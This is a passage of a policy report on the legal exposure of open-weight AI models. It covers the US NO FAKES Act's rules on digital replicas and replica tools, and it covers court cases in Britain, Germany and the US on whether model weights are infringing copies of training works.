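A developer can also avoid the problem by training only on material it has permission to use. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for reuse. They trained two models on it, with seven billion weights each, and found that they performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size. The models are small, and the best open-weight models were already far more capable. But their developers could publish the weights, code and training text without giving novelists evidence for a lawsuit.

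## The NO FAKES Act and tools that copy a voice or face

A public record of training data does little to help an actor whose face a stranger has copied. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and face. It would also ban some of the tools that make replicas, whether their weights are open or closed. An actor could sue the person who posts an adapter trained on her face, but probably not the developer of the general image model it runs on. Performers, record labels, OpenAI and YouTube support the bill, and civil-liberties groups oppose it.

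### The bill's progress

Senators circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024 and 2025, neither of which passed. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced a new version on 20 May 2026. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, says this version might have the best chance yet because of its revisions and its new backers in media and technology. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June by a unanimous voice vote, though several members had reservations. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, and the Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the duties it would place on online platforms.

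The official printing, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the committee replaced the bill's whole text with an amendment. Coons and Blackburn had drafted a replacement, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which kept the original rules on tools. Among other changes, it added some protection for people who publish an accidental lookalike and required living adults to sign licences themselves rather than through an agent.

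On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, a request that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported. In 2025, partly to protect a Tennessee law on voice cloning, Blackburn had helped defeat Cruz's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The bill is not known to have moved since September, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

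### A right over one's own replica

The U.S. Senate substitute defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. The replica must show the person doing something they never did, or fundamentally change a real performance. A cartoon of an actor would probably not count, and neither would a painting in Greg Rutkowski's style, since the bill doesn't protect artistic style.

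Everyone would have the right, famous or not. Living people could license it but not sell it. A licence from a living adult could last up to ten years and would have to describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, unless a union contract on digital replicas governed it. After death, the right would pass to heirs for ten years and could last up to 70 if they kept using the voice or likeness in public.

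The bill would make it unlawful to publish or distribute a replica without permission. Its text applies only to people who make replicas available to the public, although *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes it as also covering those who "produce" them. Someone who makes a fake video of a neighbour and shows it to nobody would not break this rule. News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody are exempt, with some limits, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

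The NO FAKES Act does not require developers to get permission before training a model. The head of the National Music Publishers' Association endorsed the bill but said musicians still needed "protections against unlicensed training".

### Three tests for tools

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) described the bill as a duty on online platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes. For open-weight models, the more important part is a separate rule against distributing certain products and services. A tool is unlawful if it meets any one of three tests:

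- **Design:** its maker "primarily designed" it to produce unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person or people.
- **Purpose:** apart from making such replicas, it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use".
- **Marketing:** its distributor, or a partner acting with the distributor's knowledge, promotes it as a tool for making such replicas.

The tests closely follow those in a 1998 US copyright law on tools for breaking copy protection. In 2000 a federal court used that law to stop a magazine from posting DeCSS, a free program that unlocked DVDs, although the program's defenders said people needed it to play films on Linux. So distributing a tool for free may not protect the distributor from liability. But DeCSS was built specifically to unlock DVDs, whereas a general image model isn't built around any particular face.

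A distributor is liable only if it also knows that the tool is unlawful or deliberately avoids finding out. For sites that host other people's uploads, a formal notice or a court order generally takes the place of that knowledge. Someone who isn't an online service can avoid liability by removing the tool as soon as feasible after learning what it is. This is much less useful to someone who trained an adapter on an actor's photographs, and so knew from the start, than to someone who reposted a folder of files without checking them.

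The most important protection for open-source developers is the safe harbour for makers of general-purpose tools. Under the bill, distributing a product does not make anyone liable, "directly or secondarily", for the replicas that users publish with it, unless the product meets one of the three tests. The developer doesn't have to keep the weights private, install a filter or monitor users. Accredited nonprofit universities get a further exemption for work with no commercial purpose, so a university laboratory could publish a voice model for research with little fear of a lawsuit under the bill.

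The safe harbour applies only to claims under the bill. State laws that cover replica tools and existed on 2 January 2025 would remain in force. Donaldson gives Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example.

### Four cases

| Case | Tests it probably meets | Who could face a claim |
|---|---|---|
| General open image model | None | Users who publish unauthorised replicas |
| Open voice model that can imitate any sample | None, unless its maker promotes it for copying a named person | Users who publish unauthorised replicas |
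| Adapter trained on one named actor without permission | Design and purpose, and marketing if the listing uses her name | Whoever posts or reposts it |
| Site that hosts all three | None as a whole, unless unlawful tools are its main business | The site, if it leaves the adapter up after a proper notice |

People use a general image model such as Stable Diffusion for landscapes, product designs and fantasy art, and it was not designed to depict one particular person. Its developer would therefore stay within the safe harbour even if thousands of users published fake photographs of the same actor. But the developer might lose that protection under the marketing test if it promoted the model as the easiest way to put her in a film she never made.

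The voice model is a harder case. It exists to copy voices, and voice actors have more to fear from it than from any image generator. But its developer had no particular speaker in mind, and the words "specifically identified" are more naturally read as requiring the tool itself to target particular people. A narrator's lawyer could argue that it is enough for users to identify the speaker by supplying a recording. But every digital replica already has to be recognisable as someone, so on that reading the words would add nothing to the tests. The model also has plenty of authorised uses. A narrator might clone her own voice to correct a misread line, or a patient might clone his before an illness takes away his speech.

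NAVA, the voice actors' association, supports the bill even though it would probably leave such a model online. The bill would still let NAVA's members sue anyone who published a clone of their voices, and give them a way to get the recording removed. A closed service that clones any voice would have the same protection as the open model.

The adapter trained on one actor without her permission is the bill's clearest target. Its maker chose her photographs and built a file that makes a general model draw her face. An individual who posted it could owe her $5,000 or her actual losses plus the profits, whichever is greater. A court could add punitive damages if the maker had knowingly broken the law. Labelling the file with the name of a film character she played would make the marketing test harder to meet, but the adapter would still produce her face. The adapter would be lawful if she had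 licensed it. The base model's developer would not be responsible for it in either case.

The hosting site's position depends largely on what kind of service it is. The bill has special rules for sites that mainly show material their users uploaded, "such as a video, image, audio file, or other similar material". A file of weights may or may not be similar enough to count. If it isn't, the site can register an agent to receive complaints and come under a similar system of notices. If it doesn't register, it can still avoid liability by removing an unlawful tool promptly once it actually knows about it. In all three situations, the practical advice is roughly that the site can keep the general models but should remove the actor's adapter when she sends a valid complaint.

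A site loses the online-service protections if its "primary function" is to distribute unlawful tools. A website devoted to celebrity adapters could therefore face claims before anyone sent it a notice, since its owners would know what they were offering. A broad model library would not lose its protections under this rule. A site that mixes many adapters for art styles, fictional characters and real people would be harder to classify, and a court might look at how many of them depict real people.

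### What removal means once copies have spread

Suppose someone posts the actor's adapter on a Monday and 4,000 people download it before she complains on Wednesday. If the site removes the file and notifies her and the uploader, it has done what the bill requires for that file, even though the downloaded copies remain on other people's computers.

The bill limits the duty to remove tools. The site must remove the tool "specifically identified" in the notice as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, and it isn't liable if it can't disable access at the location named in the notice. An individual who is not an online service also has to act only as far as feasible, much as SB 1047's final shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled.

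If some of the downloaders repost the adapter, the actor has to find each new copy and send another notice. The bill requires sites that mainly host user uploads to block some reposts of replicas, but not of tools. Once the actor reports a fake photograph, such a site must look for later uploads that match the photograph's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. A site that displays sample pictures beside its adapters would therefore have to keep the reported picture off its pages, but could leave up each new copy of the adapter that made it until the actor reported that copy.

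Extending the duty to tools would help only against reposts of an unaltered file. The most common kind of digital fingerprint, a cryptographic hash, changes completely if a single number in the file changes, so someone could train the adapter for a few more seconds and get a file that has a new fingerprint but still generates the same face. A site could use looser matching, but the bill defines a fingerprint as something effectively certain not to match two different files.

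The actor would have a better chance of finding the people involved. With a notice and a sworn declaration, she could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to identify the uploader. The site would have to provide only the information it had, which might be a name and address or a throwaway email account. A downloader who never shared the adapter would not violate the bill by keeping it. If he published a video he made with it, she could demand the video's removal and sue him.

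The maker of a closed service could respond to the same complaint by blocking requests for the actor's voice. The bill's safe harbour doesn't require the maker to do this for a general model, though the maker might do it to avoid bad publicity.

A voice can stay in use after the licence for it expires. Suppose the actor licenses a company to publish an adapter of her voice for five years. After that, the company and anyone reposting the adapter would need her permission to distribute it, but people who already had the file could keep it. The bill also lets replicas made under the licence stay in use on the licence's terms. An actor who expects to change her mind would do better to license her voice to a closed service.

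### Performers and AI companies on the same side

*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists 37 endorsers, including SAG-AFTRA, NAVA, the Authors Guild, the Human Artistry Campaign, the film studios' trade association and all three major record companies. SAG-AFTRA's letter supporting the bill gathered more than 16,000 signatures.

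Record companies have a particular reason to like the bill, because a label could sue over a fake of a singer it has under exclusive contract. The bill gives film studios no equivalent right over actors. The RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), a statement from the labels' trade association, cited support in the White House's legislative framework for AI, which SAG-AFTRA had welcomed in March.

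Groups that work against sexual abuse and for children's safety online joined them, including RAINN, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Enough is Enough. The bill doesn't let makers of sexually explicit replicas rely on its parody exemption, which matters more to these groups than anything in the bill about singers.

OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM also endorsed the bill. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer said the company was "all in". OpenAI had already supported the bill in October 2025, in a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA, after users of its Sora video app made clips of Cranston without his consent. Spotify, which signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, praised the senators' improvements but said there was still work to do.

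The bill would place few burdens on the AI companies. A general model such as OpenAI's would normally fall within the safe harbour, and the company wouldn't have to pay for training data or undergo safety tests. It would also face fewer new state laws, because the bill would override many future ones on digital replicas. YouTube would take on substantial duties to remove and match videos, but it has matched uploads against copyrighted music and film for years. A new video site would find those duties harder to meet.

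A simple explanation for the companies' support is that they prefer this bill to a rule about what they train on. The bill puts most of the liability on people who publish replicas, people who make tools aimed at particular victims, and sites that ignore complaints. OpenAI and Google might also gain if the bill made it harder for open-weight rivals to compete, but this can't be the main reason for the support, because the bill's tests treat open and closed models alike and OpenAI and IBM have both published weights themselves.

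A comparison with SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, shows how far the sides have shifted.

| Group | SB 1047 (2024) | NO FAKES Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA and NAVA | Supported | Support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supports |
| Google | Opposed | Supports, through YouTube |
| Mozilla and Hugging Face | Objected | Not among the announced endorsers |
| Center for AI Safety | Sponsored, through its political arm | Not among the announced endorsers |

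### The civil-liberties objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the civil-liberties group that opposed California's AB 412 on training data, also opposes the NO FAKES Act. Writing for the EFF in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argued that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, also oppose it.

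The censorship argument is mainly about what happens before a court rules. A site that receives a valid notice has a strong reason to remove the video at once, even if it is a parody that the bill permits. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, but must have it notarized, make a statement under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of an American court. If nobody sues, the site can put the video back after at least 14 days. A parody of a candidate posted two weeks before an election could therefore stay offline until after the vote, even if the person who posted it wins the dispute.

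Supporters can answer that the sponsors added the counter-notice in 2026 to protect speech, and that anyone who knowingly lies in a notice about a replica would owe at least $25,000. An actor might also lose work within a day of a convincing fake, so waiting for a court can also do harm. The bill protects speech better than a simple takedown system would, but it still relies on websites to judge parody, and they have little to gain by defending it.

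### Whether open-source projects would suffer most

Cato argues that open-source projects would suffer most. The safe harbour is a good answer to that concern for developers of general image or voice models, because it protects people who publish weights as fully as companies that keep them private. Programmers working on a shared tool for training adapters are probably safe too, since the tool doesn't target anyone until a user chooses the photographs.

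Cato's claim is stronger for projects whose legal position is uncertain. The purpose test refers to "commercially significant" uses, but many free models have no commercial use. Hobbyists might use a free voice model for bedtime stories, and a charity might use it to help patients speak. A court would probably count such uses, or at least require proof that the model had something to do with copying a particular person. But neither is in the text, and a company with paying customers would meet the test's wording more easily.

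The satire exemption has a similar problem because it depends on how people use a replica. Someone who makes an adapter that replicates a politician can't know whether people will use it for satire or fraud. The tests cover replicas made without authorisation from the person, a rights holder or "the law". The maker could argue that the law authorises satire, but a court would have to agree.

Several of the bill's protections against bad complaints also apply to replicas but not to tools. The $25,000 penalty for lying covers a false claim that something is an unauthorised replica, but not a false claim that a model is an unlawful tool. A registered site that reasonably believes a disputed video isn't a replica would owe only actual damages if it was wrong. The bill sets no such limit for a site that reasonably believes a model isn't an unlawful tool. If that site lost, it could owe $25,000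 for the tool, or $750,000 if it had not made a good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures.

A site might therefore remove a lawful voice model after a single complaint. The developer could send a counter-notice correctly stating that a file of weights is not itself a digital replica, but that would not address the accusation.

The rules on legal fees add to the pressure. A winning plaintiff would recover reasonable lawyers' fees, but a winning developer would recover them only if the court found that the plaintiff had not sued in good faith. A volunteer who maintained a voice model could spend a year in court proving it was lawful and still have to pay her own lawyer. Many volunteers would delete the project first, while OpenAI could treat the same lawsuit as an ordinary business cost.

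The filtering duty is a smaller worry for model libraries. It covers replicas, not model weights, begins only after a valid notice, and lets each site choose its matching method. Comparing simple fingerprints takes little computing power. The bill imposes no other duty to monitor what users post. A small site with a gallery of users' pictures would have some extra work, but a site that offered only model files would have almost none.

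Cato is therefore mostly wrong about which tools the bill would ban, but has a reasonable argument about who could least afford a dispute. Congress could address much of that argument without weakening performers' rights by counting noncommercial uses in the purpose test, penalising false complaints about tools and letting developers recover their legal costs when they win.

### Hugging Face, Mozilla and the safety groups

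The list of supporters from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn does not include Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute. Their absence doesn't show whether they oppose the bill, have concerns about parts of it or never took a position. Hugging Face and GitHub have an interest in the rules for hosts because both store files that other people upload.

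Groups focused on catastrophic risk have less at stake in the bill's text. The bill would not stop anyone from publishing a model that can write exploits or help make a virus, or require anyone to test such a model. An adapter that copies one actor's face can be unlawful under the bill even though it poses no danger to the wider public.

Safety advocates may care more about what Congress attaches to the NO FAKES Act. ArcaMax carried a report in June that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a larger package. It would combine the act with online protections for children and override some state laws on AI and child safety. If the final package overrode laws such as California's SB 53, safety advocates would have good reason to fight it. SAG-AFTRA, which backed both SB 1047 and the NO FAKES Act, would then have to decide how much state safety law to give up for a federal right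 over replicas.

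## Court cases on whether a released model is itself an illegal copy

The NO FAKES Act would protect people who publish general models, but copyright law might not. If a model's weights contain copies of protected songs or pictures, a company that publishes the weights also distributes those copies. A court ruling that weights contain such copies could make it unlawful to share many existing models, including harmless ones, so this question matters more for open release than any other in copyright law.

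A British judge ruled in November 2025 that the weights of Stable Diffusion are not an illegal copy, and that ruling is under appeal. A week later a German court ruled that two of OpenAI's closed models did contain copies of song lyrics. American judges have mostly considered instead whether companies could lawfully copy works to train a model.

### How a model memorises a work

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is and choosing one. Suppose its training data includes two 100-word texts, a song lyric that appears on thousands of websites and a newspaper notice that appears once. Training adjusts the weights towards the lyric thousands of times. If the model then gives each correct next word of the lyric a probability of 99 per cent, someone who types the title will get the whole lyric about 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about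 0.37. If it gives each correct word of the notice a probability of 50 per cent, it will get all 100 right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The model has memorised the lyric but not the notice, although nobody could find either text by opening the file of weights.

Memorisation is very uneven. Stable Diffusion's weights have room for only about two bytes per training picture, so they can't hold copies of most of the pictures. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies from the model after searching among the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in its training data.

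Books show the same pattern. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (A. Feder Cooper et al., 2025) found that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but little of most other books tested. The measurement could be precise because anyone with the weights can read off the probability of each word. Publishing a model therefore lets authors check for copies in a way that most closed models don't. But a law against memorised copies would help famous authors most, and would do little for an illustrator whose picture appeared online once.

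### Getty Images v Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the model's output after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts on its own service.

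Getty's remaining claim was one that lawyers more often use against imported pirate goods. As the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, Getty had to prove that somebody had imported Stable Diffusion into Britain or dealt in it there, that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew or had reason to believe this.

Judge Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file of weights. But she ruled that a model which has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights "do not store an infringing copy". She described them as the product of patterns and features learned during training. Getty had argued that the finished model was an infringing copy because anyone who made it in Britain would have had to copy Getty's photographs there. It had not argued that the weights contained the photographs.

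The judge let Getty appeal. According to the transcript of *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she thought the appeal had a real prospect of success on a question that no court had considered. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment has been reported.

A win for Getty would mainly affect open weights. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that people in Britain receive the weights only if they download the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably be lawful. If Stability AI lost the case, it could withdraw the download and continue to sell access to the same model. Getty's complaint is about its photographs rather than openness, but a win would give developers a good reason to keep their models closed.

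### GEMA's two cases in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI replied that its models did not store specific texts, only what they had learned from the training data as a whole, and that the people who typed the prompts were responsible for the output.

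The Munich regional court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics because people could extract them, and that it made no difference that the models stored them as probabilities. German law allows companies to copy works to analyse them, but the court decided this exception did not cover copies that remained in the finished model. OpenAI could appeal, and no higher court is known to have overturned the ruling.

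The same court went further in a case against Suno, an AI music company with a closed model. ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported on 31 July that GEMA had won the case, which covered songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of Britain's journalists' union, lists four infringements: Suno copied the songs in the United States for training, its model memorised them in Germany, it offered that model to the public, and the model reproduced the songs in its output. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but is still a copy of it.

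The finding about offering the model is the most serious for open weights. The court decided that Suno was communicating the songs to the public by offering the model, even though its customers never receive the weights. A developer who publishes weights also gives every downloader the memorised songs to keep. No German court is known to have applied this reasoning to an open-weight model.

Before releasing a model, developers can remove duplicates from the training data, which reduces memorisation, and test whether the trained model reproduces famous works. An output filter would not be enough under the Munich court's approach, because the copy in the weights is unlawful even if nobody ever extracts it.

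### Why London and Munich disagreed

GEMA could show that the models reproduced its members' work on request. Getty did not base its case on memorised photographs, so Judge Smith did not have to decide how the law would apply if Stable Diffusion could reproduce one exactly.

The two courts also applied different law. GEMA relied on an author's exclusive right to reproduce a work, which under EU law covers copies made "by any means and in any form". Getty had to show that a British rule about importing infringing articles covered the weights. It had lost its more obvious argument about copying during training because of where the training happened. The Freelance reports that the Munich court could consider training in the United States because it found that German law on royalty-collecting societies gave GEMA the right to a judgment in Germany. The court then spent 30 pages working out whether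 American law allowed the copying.

The two results are compatible if a model contains the works it can recite but not those it has only learned from. But Judge Smith's description of weights as learned patterns is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's comparison to an MP3, and a British judge who took Smith's description literally might reject even GEMA's evidence.

The European Union's highest court may give member states a common answer about AI output before it gives one about the models themselves. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. The advice doesn't bind the court, and Britain no longer has to follow the court's new rulings.

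### Andersen v Stability AI

In the US case that most directly raises the question of whether a model's weights are a copy, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in 2023. They later added Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion. The artists argue that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures, so anyone who distributes the model distributes the pictures.

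Judge William Orrick let that claim proceed in August 2024. The artists had quoted Stability AI's chief executive at the time, who boasted that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. He was wrong about most of the images, as the arithmetic above shows. But at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' plausible factual allegations are true, so Orrick's ruling means only that the artists may try to prove their case. No court is known to have ruled on their evidence.

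In November 2023, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same federal district, had dismissed as "nonsensical" an argument by authors that Meta's Llama models were themselves an infringing adaptation of their books. The authors had claimed that every model trained on a book is an adaptation of it, even if the model can't reproduce any of the text. Orrick was considering a claim about actual copies, which is narrower and easier to test.

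Even if the artists prove that Stable Diffusion contains some of their pictures, Stability AI can argue fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to keep full scans of millions of books for a search tool, partly because the public saw only short snippets and Google kept the scans secure. A company that publishes its model's weights would struggle to argue that it keeps any copies in them secure.

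### Fair use and market dilution in Kadrey v Meta

American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Sarah Silverman and twelve other authors challenged Meta's use of pirated books to train its open-weight Llama models.

Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, finding that the company had used the books for a new purpose. The authors' own expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books, so they could not show that people were getting the books from the model. The judge also refused to count the fees they might have earned by licensing the books for training. Counting them would have been circular, because Meta would owe those fees only if the training was not fair use.

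Chhabria was much more interested in a theory called market dilution. If thousands of people used Llama to write romance novels and sold them cheaply online, human novelists could lose readers and income, even if none of the books copied a sentence from any living author. Chhabria thought that such harm could defeat a fair use defence, but the thirteen authors lost because they had offered hardly any evidence of it. *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes his opinion as a roadmap for other authors.

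Judge William Alsup had rejected the idea two days earlier in a case against Anthropic, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. His comparison ignores the scale of the competition, since a model can produce far more books than a class of children could, and much faster.

Open weights could help or hurt authors who try to prove dilution. Anyone with a copy of the weights can generate novels for the price of electricity, and no company can limit the number. But no company has logs to show how many novels people generate this way.

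The law is unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, and no decision has been reported. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that a different appeals court rejected the AI company Ross Intelligence's fair use defence in September 2026. Ross had copied material owned by the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing search tool that did not generate text. The ruling is good news for creators, but it doesn't bind judges in California, and a romance novelist competes less directly with Llama's users than Thomson Reuters did with Ross.

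### In re Mosaic LLM Litigation

The next important American ruling on a developer that released its weights may come in a case that authors brought in March 2024 against MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. MosaicML had published a series of language models called MPT for anyone to download, and Databricks later released a larger model, DBRX, in much the same way.

MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, the collection of pirated books that also led to the lawsuit against Meta. As in that case, the company's openness helped the authors who sued. *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, an account by their lawyers at Saveri Law Firm, relies on a table in which MosaicML listed the training data for one of its models.

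Databricks argued that the complaint failed because the authors accused it only of copying their books in the early development of DBRX, not in the model's actual training, according to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In April 2026, Judge Charles Breyer refused to dismiss the claim. Both sides have since asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that he moved the hearing on those requests from 30 October to 18 December and will hold it by video.

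The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supports the companies. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), written with a technology-industry coalition, opposes the authors' argument that training on pirated copies can't be fair use. EFF's lawyers compare the developer to an undercover reporter who lies to get a politician's private papers, and argue that the lie should not prevent the public from learning what the papers reveal.

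EFF's main practical concern is shared datasets. University researchers and start-ups often train models on collections that others have assembled from the web, such as LAION and Common Crawl. EFF cites Mozilla research which found that at least 64 per cent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl data. Such collections inevitably contain some infringing material. EFF argues that if developers needed a clear right to every item, only the richest companies could afford the negotiations.

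This argument is stronger for web pages than for Books3. A judge could rule against developers who knowingly use a pirate library without requiring them to trace every page in Common Crawl. EFF would still object, because it thinks a developer's good or bad faith should not affect fair use. Although its argument is largely about access for small developers, EFF does not discuss the release of weights, and its argument would be the same if the models were closed.

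The authors answer that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that developers should license the books they need. Three publishers' associations support them. In the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), they contend that models exploit books for their expression and then produce substitutes, and that a growing market in training licences already exists. However, the associations' members have an interest in selling those licences, and licences from large publishers would not help a developer find the owner of an abandoned blog.

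The two sides also disagree over market dilution. EFF gives the example of the novelist Naomi Novik, who learned to write by writing fan fiction and then published fantasy novels that compete with the books she learned from. Copyright law has never treated such competition as harm. The authors can reply, as they could to Alsup, that one novelist doesn't publish thousands of books a year. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, notes that the authors quote Chhabria's warning that AI training could weaken people's incentive "to create things the old-fashioned way". CCIA answers that photocopiers and home video recorders also alarmed rights holders, and that more creative work followed.

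In a separate case in New York, OpenAI has asked the judge to strike out a paper used as evidence of dilution and an expert's report based on it. The authors' lawyers in the Mosaic case have told Breyer about the dispute.

A win for the authors in Mosaic would establish that the companies copied their books unlawfully while making the MPT models, but not that the models' weights contain the books. Breyer might then have to decide what to do about models that people have been downloading since 2023.

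### Suing a model's maker after Cox v Sony

Creators might instead try to hold a developer responsible for what its users do. Lawyers call this secondary liability, and the US Supreme Court made it much harder to prove in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The court sided with Cox, ruling that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe, as EFF quotes the decision.

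A company can still be liable if it intends its service to be used for infringement, either because it encourages people to infringe or because it tailors the service to that purpose. A developer does neither by publishing a general image model, even if it knows that some people will use it to copy cartoons. It would be at much greater risk of liability if it advertised the model as a free source of Disney characters. Someone who trains an adapter only to redraw one comic strip's characters would also be at greater risk, since a court might find that the adapter was tailored to infringement.

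In *Andersen*, the artists also accuse Stability AI of encouraging infringement. They will now need to show that the company intended people to copy their pictures. Statements by its former chief executive could be important evidence.

*Cox* does not protect a developer whose own weights contain copies, because that developer is distributing the works itself, and the artists wouldn't have to prove anything about its users. The decision makes suing over users' pictures less promising, so creators have more reason to argue that the weights are copies.

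EFF also cites *Cox* against the market dilution theory, arguing that it blames toolmakers for books their users write. The objection is only partly right, because Chhabria's approach would treat a user's romance novel as evidence about whether Meta's own copying was fair, without making Meta liable for the novel.

### Copies on people's own computers

A creator who wins in court may still be unable to get an open-weight model withdrawn. An American judge can order a defendant to stop distributing infringing copies and destroy its own, but the order doesn't reach people whom nobody can identify. Meta had this problem in 2023. It let only approved researchers download the first Llama weights, but within about a week somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the weights continued to circulate.

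Record companies once found music pirates by joining file-sharing networks and recording the internet addresses of people who uploaded songs. They sued tens of thousands of people this way. Someone who runs an image model on an offline laptop uploads nothing, and so leaves no address to record unless they publish a picture. Even then, the picture may not show which model made it.

A ruling that weights contain copies would affect businesses most, and they are easier to find than private users. Under the British rule in Getty's case, people who import an article for private use don't infringe, but a company that knowingly holds an infringing copy for its business does. After a judgment against Stability AI, a design studio could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect that the model it downloaded was unlawful.

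The studio would probably have to pay for its own defence, too. Several closed-model companies promise to cover the legal costs of business customers who are sued over the model's output. OpenAI announced its promise in 2023, and Microsoft and Google have similar ones, all with conditions. Open weights generally come without any guarantee. Meta's licence for Llama 3 even requires users to protect Meta against claims arising from their own use of the model. A few companies sell protection with open-weight models, as IBM has done for its Granite series, but someone who only downloads the file doesn't get it.

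A large company might therefore choose a closed model because of copyright, even if it had no concerns about safety. The legal risk reduces the use of open weights even without a rule against publishing them, though it will hardly affect hobbyists, who are unlikely to be sued.

### Who filed briefs with whom

People and groups outside a lawsuit can submit arguments in amicus, or friend-of-the-court, briefs. These show which organisations take sides on training and whether they care if a model is open. The largest set so far is in the New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which combines lawsuits by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge accepted 56 briefs on 6 November.

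| Case | Some supporters of the rights holders | Some supporters of the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| In re Mosaic (open weights) | Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance, STM | EFF, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, NetChoice |
| Concord Music v Anthropic (closed) | RIAA, National Music Publishers' Association, Artist Rights Alliance | EFF |
| In re OpenAI (mainly closed) | SAG-AFTRA, Writers Guilds, Copyright Alliance, RIAA, Association of American Publishers | EFF, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, NetChoice, American Library Association, Midjourney, Runway |

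The same organisations appear on the same sides whether the weights are open or closed. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) defends Anthropic, which refused to sign the July letter in favour of open weights, with many of the arguments EFF later used for Databricks. Midjourney, which keeps its models closed, filed jointly with Runway, which helped create Stable Diffusion. SAG-AFTRA opposes OpenAI in this case even though both support the NO FAKES Act.

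Music companies joined the New York case, which is mainly about books and news articles, because their own lawsuits also depend on fair use (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers*). Authors Alliance, a group of writers who want their work to reach as many readers as possible, supported OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation and several law professors supported neither party.

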